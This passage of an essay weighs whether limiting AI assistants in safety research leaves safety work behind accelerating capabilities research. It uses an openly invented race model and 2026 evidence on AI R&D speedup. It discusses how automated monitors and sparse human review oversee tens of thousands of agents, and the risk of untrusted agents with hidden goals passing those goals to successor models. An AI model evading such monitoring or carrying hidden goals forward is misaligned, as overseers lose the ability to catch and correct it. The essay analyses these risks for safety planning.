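4. Nobody slows capabilities research down.

If all four premises hold, a laboratory that restricts its safety assistants avoids the danger from those assistants but is unprepared for the more capable systems that follow. How late its safety work would be depends on how far each premise holds.

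### A race with invented numbers

Suppose that safety and dangerous capabilities each need four years of work at today's speed. If AI makes capabilities research c times as fast and safety research s times as fast, safety finishes late by

delay in years = 4/s − 4/c.

If c is 2, the dangerous capabilities arrive after two years. A safety team with a factor of 1.2, the invented figure for an assistant that only proposes, has done 2.4 years of work by then and needs another 16 months. With a factor of 1.8, the figure for an assistant that also writes code for people to run, the team has done 3.6 years of work and needs less than three more months. Both rules are fairly strict, but the safety work finishes more than a year later under the first than under the second.

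Safety findings may also go out of date. A method that keeps one model honest can fail on the next, so the team has to test it again. Suppose a new generation of models arrives every six months and each one requires three months of retesting, measured at today's speed. After two years the slower team has done only

4 × (1.2 × 0.5 − 0.25) = 1.4 years of new work.

The slower team needs another 26 months even if no more models appear, while the faster team needs about nine. If each generation required just over seven months of retesting work, the slower team would spend all its time retesting and never learn anything new.

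Retesting is one of the easier jobs to automate without an agent, because a fixed script can rerun tests that people have already designed. Agents would help more when the old tests no longer fit the new model. They have become good at a related task, reproducing published research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems could reproduce about 20% of the published results in the CORE-Bench benchmark in 2024 and had saturated it 15 months later.

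### Is capabilities research speeding up?

The best outside evidence covers a single company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR puts the true figure between 1.3 and 3. The safety team with a speedup of 1.2 would finish three months late at the low end of that range and two years late at the high end.

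One measurement behind the estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The benchmark tasks are easy to check, so the index may exaggerate progress on messier work. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other laboratories' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. With a factor of 1.4 for capabilities research, the slower safety team would be only about six months late.

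Outsiders can't settle these questions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by arguing that the details would show other developers how to go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

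Anthropic's earlier estimates were somewhat lower. In August it said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above 2 plausible. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, cites a later estimate of at least 1.5 from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

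| Evidence from 2026 | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Faster, but by less than a factor of 2 | Anthropic, self-report |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times as fast | Anthropic, self-report |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times as fast | Anthropic, self-report |
| Assessment of Anthropic, November | About 2 times as fast, possibly 1.3 to 3 | METR, using Anthropic's data |
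| Informal staff polls, October | Employees about 12 times as productive | Anthropic's employees, self-report |
| R&D Automation Index, August | Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development | Anthropic, self-report |
| "Automated research intern", September | OpenAI says it has built one | OpenAI, self-report |

The last two rows describe how much work AI does, which is different from how fast research goes. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share was below 1% in February, and Anthropic says Claude is not fully autonomous in any part of the work it measured. If Claude did 26% of the original work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only

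1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast.

The gain could be larger because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work. It is harder to estimate a speed from OpenAI's claim. The company defines its AI intern as a system that handles well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities.

The staff polls are the weakest evidence. METR gave them little weight because employees put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't carry over to a whole company. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, which is one reason individual gains don't carry over.

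Despite these doubts, the evidence favours the premise that agents are speeding up capabilities research, at least at Anthropic. How much they are speeding it up is much less certain. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls that number very uncertain.

### Would a shortage of computing power slow it down?

METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power it uses to train models. A laboratory also needs computing power to test ideas, however, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this explains more of the change than METR allows. A company whose researchers produce more ideas has a strong reason to buy more chips to test them. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

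software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

"Labour" includes work by both people and AI. If AI doubles the labour and the company doubles its computing power for research, progress becomes twice as fast. The added AI labour alone would have made progress 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46 times as fast, so it accounts for less than half of the increase. Tadepalli likewise estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. The exact share depends on how much computing power Anthropic added.

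The formula also gives a reason to doubt the staff polls. A true 12-fold gain in labour would make progress about 3.9 times as fast (12^0.55) even with no extra chips, which is about double METR's estimate.

Suppose that capabilities research in the race reaches its factor of 2 in this way, but its computing power is then held at today's level. The factor falls to 1.46, and the dangerous capabilities arrive after 33 months instead of 24. The slower safety team now finishes seven months late and the faster one six months early. This assumes that this limit on computing power doesn't affect safety experiments, which is reasonable for the deception project's short training runs but not for tests on the largest models.

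The opposite could happen if AI research feeds on itself. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, writes C for the research ability of an automated researcher and assumes that it improves in proportion to its current level:

dC/dt = kC, which gives C(t) = C₀e^(kt).

Here k is the growth rate and C₀ the starting level. Research accelerates as long as the assumption holds. Lermen notes that slow experiments, limited data, scarce hardware or a shortage of good new ideas could make the assumption false. If the factor for capabilities research started at 2 and doubled every year, the dangerous capabilities would arrive after 15 months.

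| Assumption about the race | Dangerous capabilities arrive after | Safety team at 1.2 | Safety team at 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research runs at twice today's speed | 24 months | 16 months late | 3 months late |
| The same, with retesting for each new model | 24 months | 26 months late | 9 months late |
| Computing power for capabilities research stops growing | 33 months | 7 months late | 6 months early |
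| The capabilities factor starts at 2 and doubles every year | 15 months | 25 months late | 12 months late |

METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident of this because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. In June, Anthropic had described a future in which shortages of energy and chips stall the trend, but thought it unlikely, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. A safety team would be unwise to plan around a shortage that neither Anthropic nor METR expects.

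### How much does safety research need agents?

The pessimistic argument assumes that agents would make safety research much faster if laboratories allowed it. Wen and colleagues' experiment with agents at Anthropic supports this for problems with a clear score, but Lermen argues that most safety problems lack one. A capabilities researcher can score a model on code or mathematics, and a model can't fake a high score on a well-made test of ability. The strongest models' scores on one set of real programming problems rose from about 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. Honesty and similar qualities are harder to score. Alignment researchers also have to decide what "aligned" means, a question that capabilities researchers can mostly ignore.

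This is bad news for safety in general, but it weakens the case against restrictions. If agents add little to safety research, a team loses little by giving them up. Suppose unrestricted agents sped up safety research by a factor of only 1.5. The team would finish 16 months late with a propose-only assistant and eight months late with agents, so lifting the restriction would halve the delay but not eliminate it.

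Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that capabilities researchers also struggle to evaluate AI work when no simple score exists. This should slow them down too, and companies will spend heavily on solving the problem because so many industries need a solution. But the solution might come too late, after capabilities research has become much faster, and some alignment research may be harder to evaluate than anything in other fields.

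Safety research also needs more than labour. Carlsmith lists data, staff, money, computing power and time among its other needs, and fears that laboratories won't invest enough. Anthropic disclosed that safety work received about 6% of its computing power for AI research in a sample week in July. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, the company calls both figures conservative because its capabilities total includes work that helps safety and capabilities equally.

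Measured by computing power, AI carries out about twice as large a share of safety research as of all research, which suggests that safety teams already rely on agents more than other teams do. At Anthropic, a ban on agents that applied only to safety research would therefore restrict the people who use them most.

The 6% figure also shows how cheaply a laboratory could help. Suppose it doubled the safety share to 12% by taking the chips from capabilities research. If Greenblatt's formula applied to both kinds of research, then

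- safety research would go 2^0.45 ≈ 1.37 times as fast;
- capabilities research would go (88/94)^0.45 ≈ 0.97 times as fast.

The slower safety team's delay would shrink from 16 months to under five. This estimate is probably too optimistic for a propose-only team, whose people may not have time to use the extra chips. It would fit a process-supervised assistant better, since that assistant can run experiments itself.

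An outside check on how laboratories divide their computing power would be valuable. The website Globaia reports that METR had planned one, and that Anthropic dropped it before METR reached any conclusions.

### Using agents for safety because rivals use them for capabilities

One response is to reject the restrictions and give safety researchers the fastest agents available. Carlsmith comes closest to this position. He considers restraint on capabilities extremely important, but worries that sustained global pauses will be very hard to achieve. He thinks that if the world gets only a little extra time, a great deal depends on whether AI can safely do alignment research in that time.

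The position has a practical difficulty even if the agents have no hidden goals. Lermen imagines 10,000 agents that each produce 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, or about a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand people reading for 40 hours a week could get through roughly 100 million words a day, about one ten-thousandth as much. Other AI systems would have to summarise the rest, and people could trust the summaries only if somebody had already built a trustworthy AI overseer, which is one of the things alignment research is supposed to produce.

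Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on its main internal platform at any one time in August. Automated monitors checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a further automated check, and people see about 50 of them, according to Mint. Fifty transcripts may be enough to catch an agent that attacks another company's computers, but they are far too few to find a mistaken assumption in a safety paper.

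Laboratories could still follow Carlsmith's order of work, using agents for the safety research that people can check and keeping restrictions for the rest. That wouldn't help much if the restricted research is the part that takes four years.

### Restricting both sides

Restrictions can apply to capabilities research as well as safety research. OpenAI's pause of tool use in September, for example, covered its most capable models whatever the research was for. The reasons for restricting a research assistant are at least as strong in capabilities research, where an agent with unwanted goals could pass those goals on to its successor.

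In an interview, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (Wiblin, 2026), Bengio asks companies not to use untrusted AI systems to design the next generation. He calls the practice the most dangerous bet the industry is on course to make. Because current models can often detect when they are being tested, he wants very strong evidence that a system is honest before it takes on such work.

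If only one company followed this advice, it would fall behind its competitors unless the safer system was just as useful. Bengio thinks it could be. LawZero claims that making its Predictor safe does not reduce its accuracy, and in the interview Bengio suggests that the design could outperform current models at reasoning. He argues that a model that has learned what causes what should cope better with unfamiliar situations. Developers could keep most of their current methods and data, and would mainly change the training objective and the format of the data.

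Wiblin was sceptical, since companies would presumably be investing in the idea if it made their models better. Bengio explained that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that the companies were so intent on surviving the competition that they considered only small changes to what they already did. The mathematics has been public since July, so only the second explanation still applies. It is plausible, because a leading company that moved a fifth of its staff to a new design would fall behind its main rival if the design failed. Wiblin suggested that a company already losing might be more willing to take the risk. Bengio agreed this was possible, but neither could name such a company.

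Greater accuracy wouldn't necessarily make research faster. Even if a Predictor answered every question well, people would still have to run the experiments, so a laboratory that replaced its agents with a Predictor could work more slowly without losing accuracy. LawZero plans to train small models from scratch with its method and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. That would test the claim about accuracy, but measuring research speed would require people to do research with both kinds of model.

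Bengio now wants to turn the Predictor into an agent that chooses actions by their predicted success and safety, and he believes the same safety guarantees can cover it. If he is right, safety researchers could have an assistant that runs experiments, and the restriction would slow them only a little. The agent would have to arrive soon, though. In the race, a team working at 1.2 times today's speed finishes on time only if, within about 13 months, it gets a safe agent that raises its speed to three times today's. A full-scale version of Scientist AI would cost billions of dollars, and critics of the plan expect it to arrive too late to matter.

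### Combining restrictions with a slowdown

The remaining option is to accept slower safety research and slow capabilities research too. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. A paper by the think tank IFP divides the letter into three claims, namely that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that full automation would pose serious risks, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to address them.

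The claim about full automation is the most disputable. METR found that Anthropic's research advances mainly with AI assistance, although it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. Building the option to slow down could be worthwhile either way, because governments can't negotiate and test an international agreement in the few months after automation is complete.

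Amodei joined the call in a September essay that asked for government regulation and a broader slowdown. He has spoken of gaining an extra year or two. In the hypothetical race, the slower safety team would need an extra 16 months, and the faster one would need less than three. Looser restrictions therefore need a much shorter slowdown, which may be easier to obtain.

A slowdown that begins early can also be gentler. If it starts at once, capabilities research has to fall from 2 times today's speed to 1.2 times, a cut of 40%, for the slower safety team to finish at the same moment. If it starts after a year, capabilities research has two years of work left and the safety team has 2.8. The team needs 28 months for that, so capabilities research would have to fall to

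2 / (2.8/1.2) ≈ 0.86 times today's speed,

a cut of 57%. A slowdown that meant fewer new models would also save the team some retesting.

Industry leaders disagree about who should slow AI development. The Indian Express lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI as supporters of Amodei's call, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump as opponents. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, like Huang, argued that companies would pace AI safely on their own. Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

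OpenAI has paused some of its training, so the premise that nobody slows capabilities research is not strictly true. But no pause so far has clearly changed the overall pace. METR continued assessing Anthropic for more than six weeks after Amodei's essay and still found the company moving at about twice its earlier speed. Anthropic's explanation, from June, is that a pause by one laboratory alone changes only who leads. The company proposed a system in which laboratories in several countries could slow down or pause together and verify that the others had done so.

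Verification is the difficult part. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, finds that evidence about automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy information that companies choose to release, and recommends better access to it. The METR assessment was an improvement, but readers have to take most of its evidence on trust, which a rival government would be unlikely to do. IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability.

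Computing power may be easier to verify than the way researchers work, because it requires chips, buildings and electricity. Tadepalli concludes that the importance of computing power to research is a reason to favour regulations that limit it. Such a limit would apply to capabilities researchers whether or not they used agents. To help safety researchers catch up, it would have to exempt their experiments, and somebody would have to decide which experiments counted as safety research. That could be awkward, as Anthropic's figures show, because the company already has to classify work that serves safety and capabilities equally.
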